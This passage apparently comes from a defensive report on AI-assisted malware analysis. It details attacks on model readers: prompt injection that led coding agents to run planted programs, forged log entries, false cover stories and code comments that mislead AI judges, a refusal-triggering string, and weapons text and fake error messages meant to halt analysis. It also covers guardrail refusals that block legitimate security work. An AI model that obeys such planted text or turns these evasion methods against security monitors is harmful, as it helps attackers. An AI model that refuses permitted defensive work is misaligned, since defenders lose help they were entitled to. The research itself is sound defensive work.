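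The AI Now attack succeeded with planted text that offered a plausible way to do what the user had asked. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the source code contained injection attempts, neither model found them. An injection that orders an agent to drop its task is comparatively easy to notice. The maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java, had recently planted an instruction for agents to delete code, and Claude Code detected it and stopped, though some other agents did not.

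Detecting something odd did not always prevent the attack. In some runs Claude Sonnet 5 detected that the planted program was not part of the original library, and in others Claude Opus 4.8 detected that it did not match its supposed source code, but both models still ran it. Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes. The AI Now Institute reports repeated successes but no success rate, so the experiment shows that the attack is possible and transfers between products, but not how reliable it is.

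The demonstration stops once the malicious program starts. The researchers did not try to gain higher privileges, move to other machines or escape from a sandbox. They argue that a sandbox might not have contained a real attacker, and cite two vulnerabilities in Claude Code's own sandbox that were disclosed in 2026. Those vulnerabilities are a good reason not to rely on a single sandbox, but the experiment did not test how well a sandbox contains an attack.

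Milanov and Khlaaf told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack and offered to help reproduce it, although it falls outside the companies' rules for reporting vulnerabilities. They mention no reply from either company, and reports in The Hacker News and Infosecurity Magazine do not quote one.

### No authority to execute where it matters

AI Now advises organisations, mainly those with safety-critical operations, against letting an AI agent read untrusted data if the agent can execute arbitrary code or has access to security-critical systems, including the machine it runs on. The same advice applies if the agent's output informs decisions about security or safety, or feeds an automated process that does not clean its input. AI Now also discourages modes in which a person approves each command, at least where people work under time pressure, because they may approve commands too readily.

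Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI told Infosecurity Magazine that the findings do not undermine the use of AI for defence in general. He agrees that a model update cannot fix the weakness, but blames designs in which one process reads untrusted data, can run commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier as a safeguard. His narrower conclusion fits the evidence better, because every successful run in the experiment depended on the agent's ability to execute a program, and the researchers did not test agents without that ability.

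The coding agents and FireEye's decompiler failed in similar ways. Both ran code to inspect more thoroughly, and did so on a machine that the attacker could benefit from controlling. FireEye could fix its flaw in two days, whereas the agents used an ability that their makers had given them on purpose. A pipeline's inspection tools must not have authority to execute anything on a machine that holds passwords or private data, can reach other systems, or can change the catalogue. Malware laboratories run hostile code every day without breaking this rule, because they use machines they are about to wipe.

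A payload can attack the ordinary software around the model as well as the model. A builder might give the model no tools but still unpack archives or extract text from PDFs under an account that can write to the database. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the PDF parser could then alter the catalogue before the model had read anything. Like Defender's content process, these programs need to run with few rights and no access to passwords.

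A classifier that approves commands does not satisfy the rule, because the agent can still execute commands and the classifier has to judge ones that an attacker can make look routine. Having the operating system deny the process permission to run programs removes the need for that judgment. For the model itself, the surest way to follow the rule is to give it no tools, provided the surrounding software does not execute its output.

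AI Now's warning about output still applies to a model without tools. If a team uses the model's verdicts to decide which files to block or investigate, an attacker can do damage just by causing a false verdict.

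## False verdicts and misleading summaries

An attacker can use text inside a sample to mislead the reader into a false report in three ways. The first is a direct command to give a particular answer, which works only if the reader obeys it over the operator. The second is a forgery, which makes the attacker's text look like something from a source the reader trusts, such as a note from the security team or the marker that ends the log. The third is a cover story, which is a false but coherent explanation of the evidence. It contains no commands, so a reader that does exactly what the operator asked can still reach the wrong conclusion.

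A defence against one of these attacks may do nothing against another. For example, a model trained to ignore commands in its data may still treat false claims in that data as true.

Attackers also combine these techniques. FRUITSHELL's comment both discourages analysis and claims that the script generates prime numbers. As Fetterman notes, the script contains no such code, so a reader that compares the comment with the code can detect the false claim.

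### Commands and forgeries in security logs

Pandey and Bhujang tested commands and forgeries in log analysis. For each condition they used 200 artificial log entries, of which 120 showed signs of an attack, such as SQL injection, and 80 were harmless. They added hostile text to each malicious entry, in a field that an outsider can fill. They then had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response.

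They tried four types of hostile text, using direct commands, forged authority (a claim that a security administrator has cleared the event), forged structure (a fake end to the log, followed by a finished verdict) and commands made to look like encoded text. They also compared four setups for the model reading the logs. The simplest put the log fields straight into the prompt. The second put tags around each field and warned the model that the contents were untrusted data. The other two kept the tags and the warning, and added either a filter for suspicious keywords or a requirement that the output be one of a few fixed options. With three tasks, this makes 48 conditions. The table gives the percentage of malicious entries on which the attack succeeded.

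| Task | Hostile text | No defence | Tags and warning | With keyword filter | With fixed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Direct command | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label | Forged authority | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Label | Forged structure | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
| Summary | Direct command | 7 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Summary | Forged authority | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Summary | Forged structure | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
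| Response | Direct command | 9 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Response | Forged authority | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
| Response | Forged structure | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |

The table leaves out the commands made to look encoded, which failed in all twelve of their conditions. Pandey and Bhujang only put an encoding label in front of plain text, so this result can't be applied to commands that an attacker has actually encoded.

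Direct commands never produced a benign label. Pandey and Bhujang note that developers train models against the best-known wording. Forged authority succeeded far more often, with 82 of 120 malicious entries labelled benign when the reader had no defence. Tags and a warning cut this to 15%, but with fixed output it was 33%. The main results have a margin of error of about seven to nine percentage points, so the gap between 15% and 22% may be chance, while the gap between 15% and 33% is harder to attribute to chance. Limiting the output cannot stop the forged claim from influencing the model, because the model has already read it. That explains why the limit does not help, but not why it would do harm. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a choice between two labels pushes the model toward benign, yet they list three labels when describing this defence.

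The average attack success rate across all tasks and attacks fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed output. These averages make the defences look more effective than they are, because they include attacks that hardly ever worked and that a competent attacker would drop.

The two researchers also built a simulated analyst based on earlier published findings. It predicted that direct commands would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended classifier, but the rate with the real model was 0%. Success rates evidently go out of date quickly, and the rates measured in this study will too. They come from one model reading artificial logs, and the attacker had no chance to see the result and try again.

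### Corrupted summaries without a false label

Without defences, forged structure corrupted 96% of summaries but only 17% of labels. A summary can go wrong in more ways than a label because it also depends on which evidence the model includes and how strongly it words that evidence. Pandey and Bhujang counted an attack as successful if the summary accepted the injected instruction, left out the intrusion, or ended with a benign verdict that the log contradicted.

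The paper reports that none of these summaries contained an explicit benign label, so a monitor that searched for such labels would have missed almost every successful attack. The 0% figure needs some caution because the paper does not define what counts as a label in free text. Its one printed example, about an entry with an obvious SQL injection, includes a statement that the entry had been classified as benign. Still, a summary that describes the traffic correctly but omits the attack contains no label to find and gives an analyst no reason to open the log.

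A pipeline can compare the summary with evidence from outside the model. If an ordinary pattern search finds SQL injection in an entry and the summary doesn't mention it, the pipeline can send both to a person. Pandey and Bhujang also recommend that the model cite the specific fields behind any benign judgement. They did not test this, and a misled model could cite the forged field, but the analyst would then at least see that the judgement depended on text the attacker wrote.

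False advice was less common than false summaries, at 39% or below. It may do more damage, though, because each success left a defender facing a real attack with advice that no action was necessary.

### Cover stories that give no commands

In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested cover stories for malware by adding a small block of text to malicious Windows programs, in a part of the file that never runs. The text presented the program as a real security product and explained its suspicious abilities, such as capturing the screen and watching the clipboard, as normal for one. The story was plausible because real security software does some of these things. They also changed some of the file's metadata to match, but left the program's code unchanged.

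As in VirusTotal's Code Insight, ordinary software extracted evidence from each file and a model judged it. The verdict could be benign, unknown, suspicious or malicious. Gemini 2.5 Pro had labelled 35 of 50 malicious files as malicious before the change, and the team used those 35 for the test. Let B be a file's verdict before the change and A its verdict afterwards. The strict success rate is

|{files with B = malicious and A = benign}| / |{files with B = malicious}|,

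and the soft success rate replaces the condition A = benign with A ≠ malicious.

Gemini labelled 30 of the 35 files benign when the researchers added the cover story, and gave one other file a verdict less severe than malicious. It labelled none of them benign when the researchers embedded direct commands in the same files instead. Because the model and the files were the same in both tests, this is the best evidence that resistance to commands does not protect a reader from a false explanation.

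GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did not label any of the 35 files benign, but GPT-5.5 Pro labelled 25 of them suspicious rather than malicious, and Claude Opus 4.7 did the same for 15. This can still help an attacker, because analysts usually start with the files labelled malicious and may reach the suspicious ones much later. The cover story may not have caused all of these downgrades, because the team chose the files by Gemini's original verdicts, and GPT-5.5 Pro labelled nine files suspicious both with and without the cover story. For files that the models still labelled malicious, their reported confidence fell slightly, by 0.074 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 0.019 for Claude Opus 4.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

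The story works best when it explains what the file does. In a simpler version of the test, the text described the malware as an academic sample, which doesn't explain its behaviour, and Gemini labelled 14 of the 35 files benign. That rose to 18 when the text described the malware as an authorised security test, and to 29 when it described a security product. The security-product story fitted less well on 40 malicious Linux files, most of which resembled botnet programs for small connected devices. Gemini labelled 16 of them benign, while the other two models labelled none benign and lowered only four verdicts between them.

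A poor story can backfire. In small pilot tests, contradictory details made the models treat the file as an impostor. When Claude Opus 4.7 kept its malicious verdict, it often wrote that legitimate products rarely contain text defending them to analysts. The test was small, with one model call per file, and the researchers did not run the altered programs to confirm that they still worked.

Another 2026 paper named *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) studies a similar trick in source code. An AI agent wrote code with a real flaw, a missing check that can crash a program, and then added a comment claiming that another part of the software made the flaw impossible. Without the comments, four AI systems that look for vulnerabilities each found between 105 and 115 of the 125 flaws. The comments made the systems reverse between 91% and 100% of those findings.

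These rates are not comparable with Gemini's 30 out of 35, because the attacking agent could read the system's reasoning and try up to 60 comments on each flaw, and one success was enough. The targets also ran on small or older models, including GPT-4o. On the first attempt, no style of comment worked more than 37% of the time. The differences between styles are still informative. After refinement, a fake step-by-step security analysis worked in 81% of cases and fake output from various analysis tools in 70–74%, compared with 69% for a plain note. Fake test results did worse than the plain note, at 46%. One system's output included the objection that passing tests might not cover every real situation.

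The system that failed every time was a debate between several AI agents, one of which was assigned to defend the code. In about 30% of the successful attacks, the agent looking for flaws resisted the comment, but the defending agent repeated the comment's claim and the reviewers accepted it. Adding more agents gives little protection if they all read the same false comment and one has a role that favors accepting it.

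### Separating facts from a file's claims about itself

The simplest defence against a cover story is to warn the model. Choi and colleagues told Gemini that attackers control a file's strings and metadata, and that it should treat a file's description of itself as a claim to verify. They did not mention cover stories. In a new run without the warning, Gemini labelled 29 of the 35 malware files benign. With the warning, it labelled 15 benign, and no file's verdict got worse. That is a large improvement from a few sentences, but Gemini still labelled 43% of the malware benign.

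One likely reason is that the model cannot verify what it reads. The file may contain a well-known company's name, but the name alone does not show who made the program. Choi and colleagues therefore want ordinary software to check such claims before the model reads them. A Windows program can carry a digital signature, and software can check whether the signature is valid and identify who issued the program. The extraction stage would then give the model two lists, one of facts it has checked and one of claims found in the file, with each claim marked as verified, unverified or contradicted.

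Suppose a file is presented as coming from a particular security company. A valid signature from that company would verify the claim, and one from somebody else would contradict it. Without a signature, the claim is unverified, and the reader should not use it to support a benign verdict. The reader should not treat the missing signature as proof of malice either, since plenty of harmless software is unsigned. Choi and colleagues accept that an analyser may label uncertain files suspicious, as long as it does not label a file benign because of an unverified claim.

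They did not build or test this design. It would also have gaps, because criminals sometimes sign malware with stolen certificates. For a forum post or a jailbreak, the pipeline may be able to verify little beyond where and when it collected the text and which words the text contains. Separating verified facts from claims is still useful there, because a post's statement that it is a harmless research example would be listed as a claim.

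Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested related defences for source code. Instructions to distrust comments gave little protection and sometimes increased the attack's success. It worked better to analyse a copy of the code without comments in a separate call, then give that result to the model that saw the full version. The most effective defence across all four systems was a filter that removed any comment whose claims the visible code could not confirm. But the filter was another language model, so it had to read the hostile comments too.

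### Attacks on models used as judges

A reader that issues verdicts is an "LLM-as-a-judge", the research term for a model that scores or labels other material. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) surveys 45 studies of such models, including several on how to attack them. Most of the attack results come from older models, and many of the judges scored essays or answers rather than malware, so the success rates don't transfer directly to a malware reader.

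A study by Maloyan and Namiot complicates the finding that direct commands no longer work. A plain command to the judge did better than a more elaborate technique on all five models tested. The study's attacks succeeded on average 50–68% of the time on open models and 27–44% on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The 0% that Pandey and Bhujang measured therefore applies to one model with one set of commands, and anyone who builds a reader still has to test direct commands on it.

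Some attacks fit none of the three mechanisms. Zhao and colleagues found that trivial inputs, such as a punctuation mark or a stock phrase that opens a line of reasoning, could make judges accept wrong answers up to 80% of the time. These inputs contain no false claim for a fact-checker to catch. Li and colleagues tried 15 attacks on 12 models and found that the wording of the judge's prompt could change the judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. A team that rewrites its judge's prompt should therefore repeat its security tests.

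An attacker may also be able to change the judging criteria. Ding and colleagues cut a judge's accuracy on harmlessness by 27.9% by making small edits to its written criteria, yet the judge still performed well on the usual validation tests. A cataloguing pipeline's criteria include its definitions of malicious, suspicious and benign, so the team should control who can edit them as strictly as it controls code changes.

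The strongest defence in Maloyan and Namiot's study was a committee of seven models with different architectures, which reduced attack success to between 10% and 19%. The results from Choi and colleagues also support comparing models. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 labelled none of the 35 files benign, so sending every disagreement to a person would have caught all 30 of Gemini's false verdicts. But the researchers fixed their text in advance, and an attacker who could test it against every model in the committee might do better.

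Conventional antivirus software is also useful for comparison, though it can fail at the same time. Windows Defender detected 39 of the 50 original Windows files, but missed 10 of those 39 after the researchers added the cover story. Defender does not interpret the story, so the added section and altered metadata presumably disturbed the patterns it searches for.

### What attackers have tried so far

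Attempts in real malware have mostly been cruder than these experiments. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a program called Skynet, which someone in the Netherlands uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal in June 2025. It contained a command telling AI models to forget all earlier instructions and report that they had found no malware. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 both ignored the command and continued their analysis. The program looked half finished and printed the data it collected on the infected computer's screen, so it may have been an experiment. Its failure against these two models is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that more careful attempts would also fail.

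Fetterman describes a broader collection of 84 samples, whose best techniques have a 35% success rate. An attacker with a single file would usually fail at that rate, but one who needs only one of several variants to pass has better odds. If each of five variants had an independent 35% chance, the probability of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%. Real variants are unlikely to be independent, because a reader that rejects one may reject the others for the same reason.

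It is also unclear how much of this material comes from criminals. Fetterman cites a Google report that FRUITSHELL was in active use, but Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes it as a script for penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission. Either way, other people copied its comment.

Attackers have also written messages to AI reviewers on web platforms. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a script with thousands of lines of notices in several languages telling AI reviewers that the code was safe. Cloudflare then inserted similar notices into 100 scripts it knew to be malicious or abusive, and tested seven models. Without notices, the models detected 67% of the scripts. Detection fell to 53% when notices made up less than 1% of a file, but was about 98–99% when they made up more than a quarter.

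File size probably explains most of Cloudflare's finding that subtle notices work and excessive ones give the attacker away. Twenty notices make up a much larger share of a short script than of a long one. Even without notices, the models detected only 18% of scripts above three megabytes and at least 94% of those below half a megabyte. Among scripts of similar size, adding one or 20 notices changed detection by about seven percentage points at most. One of the cheaper models was an exception, and its detection rate fell from 90% to 67% on the same scripts when the researchers added 20 notices. For the other models, surrounding the malicious code with a large library hid it much better than any reassuring notice did.

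Phishers seem to use bulk text in a similar way. IT Brew reports that Sublime Security, an email-security company, found phishing emails with long stretches of dull, harmless text hidden in them to get past AI filters. This text contains no instructions either, and only makes the message look more ordinary.

### Is the text always detectable?

The cover stories from Choi and colleagues are a good test of Fetterman's claim that plaintext aimed at an AI analyst is always detectable. The extraction software easily found them and passed them to the model, so they were visible in that sense.

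But finding a passage is easier than recognising it as an attack. Ordinary software also contains company names, version numbers and descriptions of what the program does. Cisco Talos searches for text addressed to AI systems, but a cover story doesn't have to address anyone. A search broad enough to find cover stories would also flag genuine security products. Fetterman's claim is stronger for the malware he set out to study, which he defines as containing natural-language instructions meant to influence automated analysis. A file with a good cover story falls outside that definition, so the absence of such files from the 84 samples is no evidence that attackers aren't using the technique.

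A pipeline is more likely to expose a cover story if it checks whether the file fits it. If a program is presented as a well-known product but lacks its maker's signature, or is far smaller than the real product, the mismatch is evidence against the cover story, and a word search would miss it.

### Detectors that respond to style

Many teams put a specialised detector in front of the model or use one to label jailbreaks. These detectors can also give false verdicts when nobody is attacking them, because they may respond to how a prompt looks and miss what it asks for.

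For *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), researchers at CeSIA, a French AI-safety centre, tested five specialised misuse detectors in early 2025. They separately varied whether a request was harmful and whether it came in a jailbreak. According to the team's post on the paper, most of the detectors recognised a harmful request only if it came in a jailbreak. Two, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, detected none of the plainly worded requests in some of the most dangerous categories. The detectors also flagged harmless requests in jailbreak templates, such as a question about how to make hot chocolate. General-purpose models did better than the specialised detectors when the researchers simply asked them whether a prompt was harmful or benign.

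The comparison is a little unfair to products built only to detect jailbreaks, since "jailbreak" is arguably the right label for a harmless question about hot chocolate wrapped in a jailbreak template. It would be a mistake to treat that label as meaning "harmful". Surface features can also mislead detectors when there is no jailbreak. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

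Specialised systems have since improved. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a successor to the CeSIA benchmark, compared 33 systems from 17 developers. The best specialised filters now match the best general models at recognising harmful content, with detection rates of 93–96%, and typically run about five times faster. General models still had the higher median detection rate on three of four jailbreak datasets and raised fewer false alarms. Two dedicated detectors performed best on prompt injection. The choice of detector therefore depends on whether a team needs to label harmful content, jailbreaks or prompt injections.

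A catalogue of attacks should record the technique and the harm in separate fields. A single "malicious" label would not distinguish the hot-chocolate prompt, which uses a jailbreak technique but requests nothing harmful, from a plainly worded request for help building a bomb, which uses no jailbreak.

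## Refusals and halted analysis

An attacker can protect a malicious program by pasting in a plainly worded request for help building a bomb. If the model reading the program refuses to continue, the program gets no verdict, and a poorly designed pipeline will let it through.

### Four ways to stop a reader

A refusal can come from the model, which reads the sample and declines in words, or from a guardrail, which can cut off a model that is analysing the sample well. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes guardrail refusals on a malicious package that contained weapons-related text. In the blocked runs, the model had begun to point out the suspicious code, and even the planted text, before the guardrail replaced its answer with a refusal, so a more capable model would not have helped.

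An attacker can also fake a technical failure so that the model gives up on a working session, or use padding to fill the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

| What happens | What stops the analysis | What the pipeline may receive |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | The model declines the task | Ordinary text with no verdict in it |
| Block by a guardrail | A filter around the model | A refusal notice, sometimes after part of an answer |
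| Faked technical failure | The model believes a false error message | A report that the analysis could not finish, or a shortened one |
| Exhausted context window | The sample does not fit | An error, or a verdict on only part of the file |

Software can easily miss these outcomes. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, Claude's API returns a guardrail block as a successful response, with "refusal" in the field for the stop reason. A block in a batch job also counts as a success, so a team that monitors only error rates would see nothing wrong. The model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text.

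### The string that stopped Claude

A guardrail can interrupt an answer halfway, so developers need to check that their software handles this. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* provided a test string, a fixed sequence of characters that made the API return a refusal. Developers could use it to test their software without writing a prompt that broke the rules.

But the string worked no matter who supplied it. An attacker could put it in a support ticket, a wiki page, a log or anything else that an application copied into Claude's context (Frichette, *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*). If the application saved the conversation and resent it with each new request, every later request failed until someone removed the string. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), a blog post apparently written by an AI agent, reports that someone put the string on the agent's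 Wikipedia talk page, and that the agent's session ended every time its scheduled program fetched the page.

A halted security check is more serious. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes an automated assessment in which the model reads a document and decides which checks to run. If the document contains the string, the run ends before any check starts, and the record can look like that of a normal completion.

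In *Blocking Claude*, aphyr describes putting the string on web pages to keep Claude away, which worked in some parts of a page but not in others. According to SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), leaked code from the Shai-Hulud worm contained the string to stop Claude Code from analysing the code. Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026, and the documentation no longer lists it.

Frichette sees the problem as a risk in how developers integrate Claude rather than a vulnerability in Claude itself. That seems generous to Anthropic, because a test setting in the request, which only the developer controls, would have served the same purpose without letting outsiders trigger refusals.

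clawtom compares the string with the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus products flag by design so that people can check their scanner without using real malware. The purpose is the same, but EICAR is much harder to misuse. Under its definition, the file has to begin with the test text and contain almost nothing else, so a copy pasted into a long log should not set off an alarm. A scanner that flags the file also carries on with the next one, whereas Anthropic's string ended the reading of everything else in the same context.

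A closer parallel is the "anti-virus assisted attack", which Wressnegger and colleagues described in 2017. The attacker plants a malware signature in the victim's legitimate data, and the victim's virus scanner deletes the data. Both attacks use a security tool's automatic response against its owner, although the refusal string deleted nothing. The planted content itself can be harmless in both cases.

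### Weapons text in malware

Text on a forbidden subject can also trigger a guardrail, though less predictably than the test string did. In June 2026, researchers found such text in packages on PyPI, the public repository of Python software.

*Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, by the software-security company Socket, covers the Hades wave of the Shai-Hulud attacks, which steal developers' passwords and access keys and use them to publish more infected packages. The worm's source code has been public since May 2026, so Zscaler is less certain who is behind the later waves (*Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution*, 2026). Socket counted 37 malicious package files over one weekend, then found 23 more. The password-stealing script opens with a long comment containing fake system instructions. According to SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects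 23 PyPI package versions*, the comment tells the model to help produce biological and nuclear weapons.

The comment does nothing when the script runs, so the attacker evidently wrote it for AI analysis. What the attacker wanted the AI to do is less clear. Socket thinks the comment was meant to provoke a refusal or otherwise derail the analysis, while StepSecurity, another security company, reads it as an order to ignore the code below and report the package as clean. Both companies list the same infected version of ensmallen, a machine-learning package, so they were probably looking at the same comment. It may well contain both kinds of text.

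Neither company reports that the comment fooled a product. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* mentions one user whose chat with Anthropic's Fable model paused on the file, and calls this unscientific. Socket's own AI scanner correctly described one of the malicious packages, but that package did not include the script with the comment, so this does not show whether the trick works.

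Cohen, who works at the software-security company JFrog, ran the most useful test. The sample belonged to the same wider campaign but came from npm, the JavaScript counterpart of PyPI, and it opened with text imitating classified documents about weapon systems. Cohen gave the file to several models through their chatbots, over APIs, inside Claude Code and on a local machine. Every Claude setup blocked the analysis. Gemini's API also blocked it, but Gemini's chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the hidden code.

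Cohen does not say how many times each test ran, and warns that the results will change as companies adjust their guardrails. Still, the test is good evidence that planted text can stop some widely used models from analysing a package. It does not show that a commercial scanner let the package through. For that to happen, the scanner would also have to treat a refusal as a pass.

ESET, the Slovak security company, found a similar comment in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. The script downloads a program that installs further malware. Its comment contains a request for guidance on building a nuclear weapon, and ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. The intent is again plain and fits the group's habits, since its malware in other recent attacks checked whether common analysis tools were running. ESET infers that the group thought the target's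 defences might include an AI system. That is plausible, but adding a comment takes almost no effort, so the group may have been guessing. ESET does not report testing the script on any product.

### Fake failures and padding

macOS.Gaslight, named by SentinelLABS, is Mac malware that steals browser data and saved passwords and gives its operator remote control. SentinelLABS links it to North Korea with high confidence. The program contains no weapons text, but it does contain 38 fake system messages. Some are false reports that an access token has expired, that the computer has run out of memory or disk space, or that an operation keeps failing. Others are bogus warnings about injection vulnerabilities. The messages imitate the layout in which an analysis program might pass data to its model, so that the model mistakes them for messages from its own system.

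SentinelLABS concludes that the aim was to make an AI agent abort, shorten or refuse its analysis. The number of messages and their imitated layout support this, and suggest more effort than pasting in a single comment. But the researchers examined the program without running it and report no test of the messages on a model. They note that none of VirusTotal's static engines detected the file in late June, a month after its upload. The fake messages can't have caused this, because engines that match byte patterns don't process them as messages.

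A pipeline can defend against this with fairly little effort, because a real failure leaves evidence outside the model. The operating system can record whether memory ran out, and the program that called the model can check whether its access token is still valid. That program should determine whether a run has failed. If the model reports a crash that the surrounding software did not record, the mismatch is a reason to inspect the sample.

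ESET also describes an npm package whose main file repeated one stock phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code, apparently to exhaust the context window. The danger is greatest if the pipeline silently cuts long files to fit, because the reader then returns a well-formed verdict, without a refusal or error, on a file whose harmful part it never received. The extraction software can record how many bytes of the sample it passed on, and the pipeline can apply a benign verdict only to those bytes.

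### Who should control the guardrail

Security teams also run into refusals when nobody has planted anything to trigger them, because explaining malware resembles helping to write it. Cisco Talos' *The Safety Penalty* is named for the time defenders lose when a provider's filters block legitimate work. Its main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). The switch delayed the response.

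Talos argues that refusals don't hinder attackers, because they can choose models that don't refuse. It wants each organisation to set its own guardrails and be able to lift specific ones temporarily under authorised conditions.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that the AI capabilities that can help defenders find and fix weaknesses can also help malicious actors. A provider usually cannot tell from a request who sent it, because an analyst and a thief who wants to improve a stolen program may paste in the same file with the same question. Providers therefore filter by default and relax the filters for people whose identity they have checked. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* acknowledges that security professionals may be affected while the company adjusts its classifiers, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) warns that classifiers may interrupt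 malware analysis outside its programme.

Talos is right that a team needs a plan for refusals, but two of its claims are in tension. It argues that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, a defender with an open-weight model ready loses little when the main model refuses, and refusals mostly hurt teams without a fallback. Talos replies that most organisations lack the skill to switch during a crisis. That is a good reason to prepare a fallback in advance, but a weaker reason to oppose providers having filters at all.

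Under the current terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), malware analysis falls within Defense Access, the lowest of three tiers:

- Organisations and individuals on paid plans can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Individuals show government identification, and organisations go through business verification.
- Applicants need multi-factor login and must replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 the login has to resist phishing, and long-lived keys are no longer allowed.
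- Anthropic retains data from the programme to monitor misuse, with exceptions for some organisations.
- Access covers internal work only. Work for customers needs separate approval, and Anthropic does not yet approve products in which customers can prompt the model.

A company that sells access to its catalogue would therefore have to apply twice. It should also ask whether unedited summaries count as the model's raw output, which customers of an approved product are not allowed to see. The programme covers recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, so it does not help a pipeline that runs on the smaller Haiku model.

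OpenAI introduced its own programme in February 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, the company then released a model that refuses legitimate security work less often and can examine compiled programs for malware. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that its Daybreak programme has had a Blue and a Red tier since August. In November, OpenAI released its newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small number of approved customers because of concerns about misuse, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026). *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), an entry in the product directory TrustList, lists Red access, further approval, single sign-on and multi-factor login as conditions. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model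 for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, so a team that only catalogues malware has little reason to want it.

Vetted access may not help against Hades or GuardBreaker, because Anthropic's programme reduces interruptions from its cyber safeguards, while the planted texts concern nuclear and biological weapons. The programme's terms do not commit Anthropic to changing its filters for those subjects. Approved users may also meet some refusals in permitted security work, so their pipelines still need a procedure for handling refusals.

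### From a refusal to a verdict

The pipeline should first record a refusal as a separate outcome. Cohen, Zscaler and ESET warn against treating a missing verdict as a pass, and Olejnik suggests the label "assessment incomplete". For Claude, the software has to read the field that gives the reason for stopping. To catch refusals written as ordinary text, the pipeline can require every answer to fill a fixed verdict field and record "no verdict" when that field is empty. It should also discard partial answers, because a fragment might describe only the harmless library code at the top of a file, and a later program could treat it as a complete summary.

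The entry should include the model, the part of the sample it received and the provider's reason for the refusal, if given. Claude's API now names the policy category behind a block, which is useful evidence because there is no obvious reason for a charting package to trigger a biological weapons filter. Cohen treats text written to manipulate an analyser as a warning sign in itself. That works for program files but not for a collection of jailbreaks, where requests for forbidden help are normal and a refusal gives little evidence of what the author wanted from the reader.

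After a refusal, the pipeline discards the context and tries again with a narrower extract. Anthropic warns that a conversation will keep producing refusals until the developer removes the refused turn, and that sending the same request to the same model usually fails again. A refusal then affects only one sample, as long as each sample has its own call.

The extract might be a script's code without its comments, or the list of outside functions that a compiled program calls. Removing known trigger text beforehand can prevent some refusals. But a benign verdict on an extract applies only to the extract, because the attacker may have put the harmful code in the same part as the trigger. A malicious verdict can apply to the whole file, since one harmful part is enough to make the file malicious.

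If the narrower extract also fails, the pipeline sends the sample to another model. Anthropic recommends a different Claude model and can make the switch automatically, except from Haiku 5.5, where developers have to build the retry themselves. Cohen's results support switching to another company's model, because every Claude setup blocked the same file. Cisco Talos suggests a gateway that detects refusals and sends those requests to a smaller model the team controls. Lowering the reasoning setting may also help, since Talos tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning levels and found that higher levels sometimes produced blocked responses.

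The fallback creates a weakness that Talos does not discuss. If cover stories fool the smaller model but not the main one, an attacker can put both a trigger and a cover story in the file. The trigger gets the file past the main model, and the cover story then misleads the smaller one. The pipeline should therefore accept a benign verdict from the fallback only if a second model, ordinary detection software or a person confirms it.

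Ordinary detection should keep running whatever the models return. Socket points out that pattern matching, code parsing and behavioural rules still work on the Hades files. Cohen's npm package also had warning signs that could be detected without AI. For example, it ran a program on installation, although it supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe data and have nothing to run.

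### When refusals flood the review queue

Samples that still have no verdict go to a person. Talos notes that human review is slow and may give an intruder time to finish the attack. ESET expects attackers to exploit this delay by steering AI agents toward actions that need human approval.

Neither gives figures, but a rough calculation shows the scale. If 0.1% of VirusTotal's two million daily samples ended in an unresolved refusal and each took 15 minutes to review, the reviews would take 500 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 60 people. At that speed, two analysts can clear 64 files in an eight-hour day, so a thousand files with the same planted comment would occupy them for about 16 days. Changing one byte in each copy gives it a new hash, so the laboratory's usual check for duplicates would miss it.

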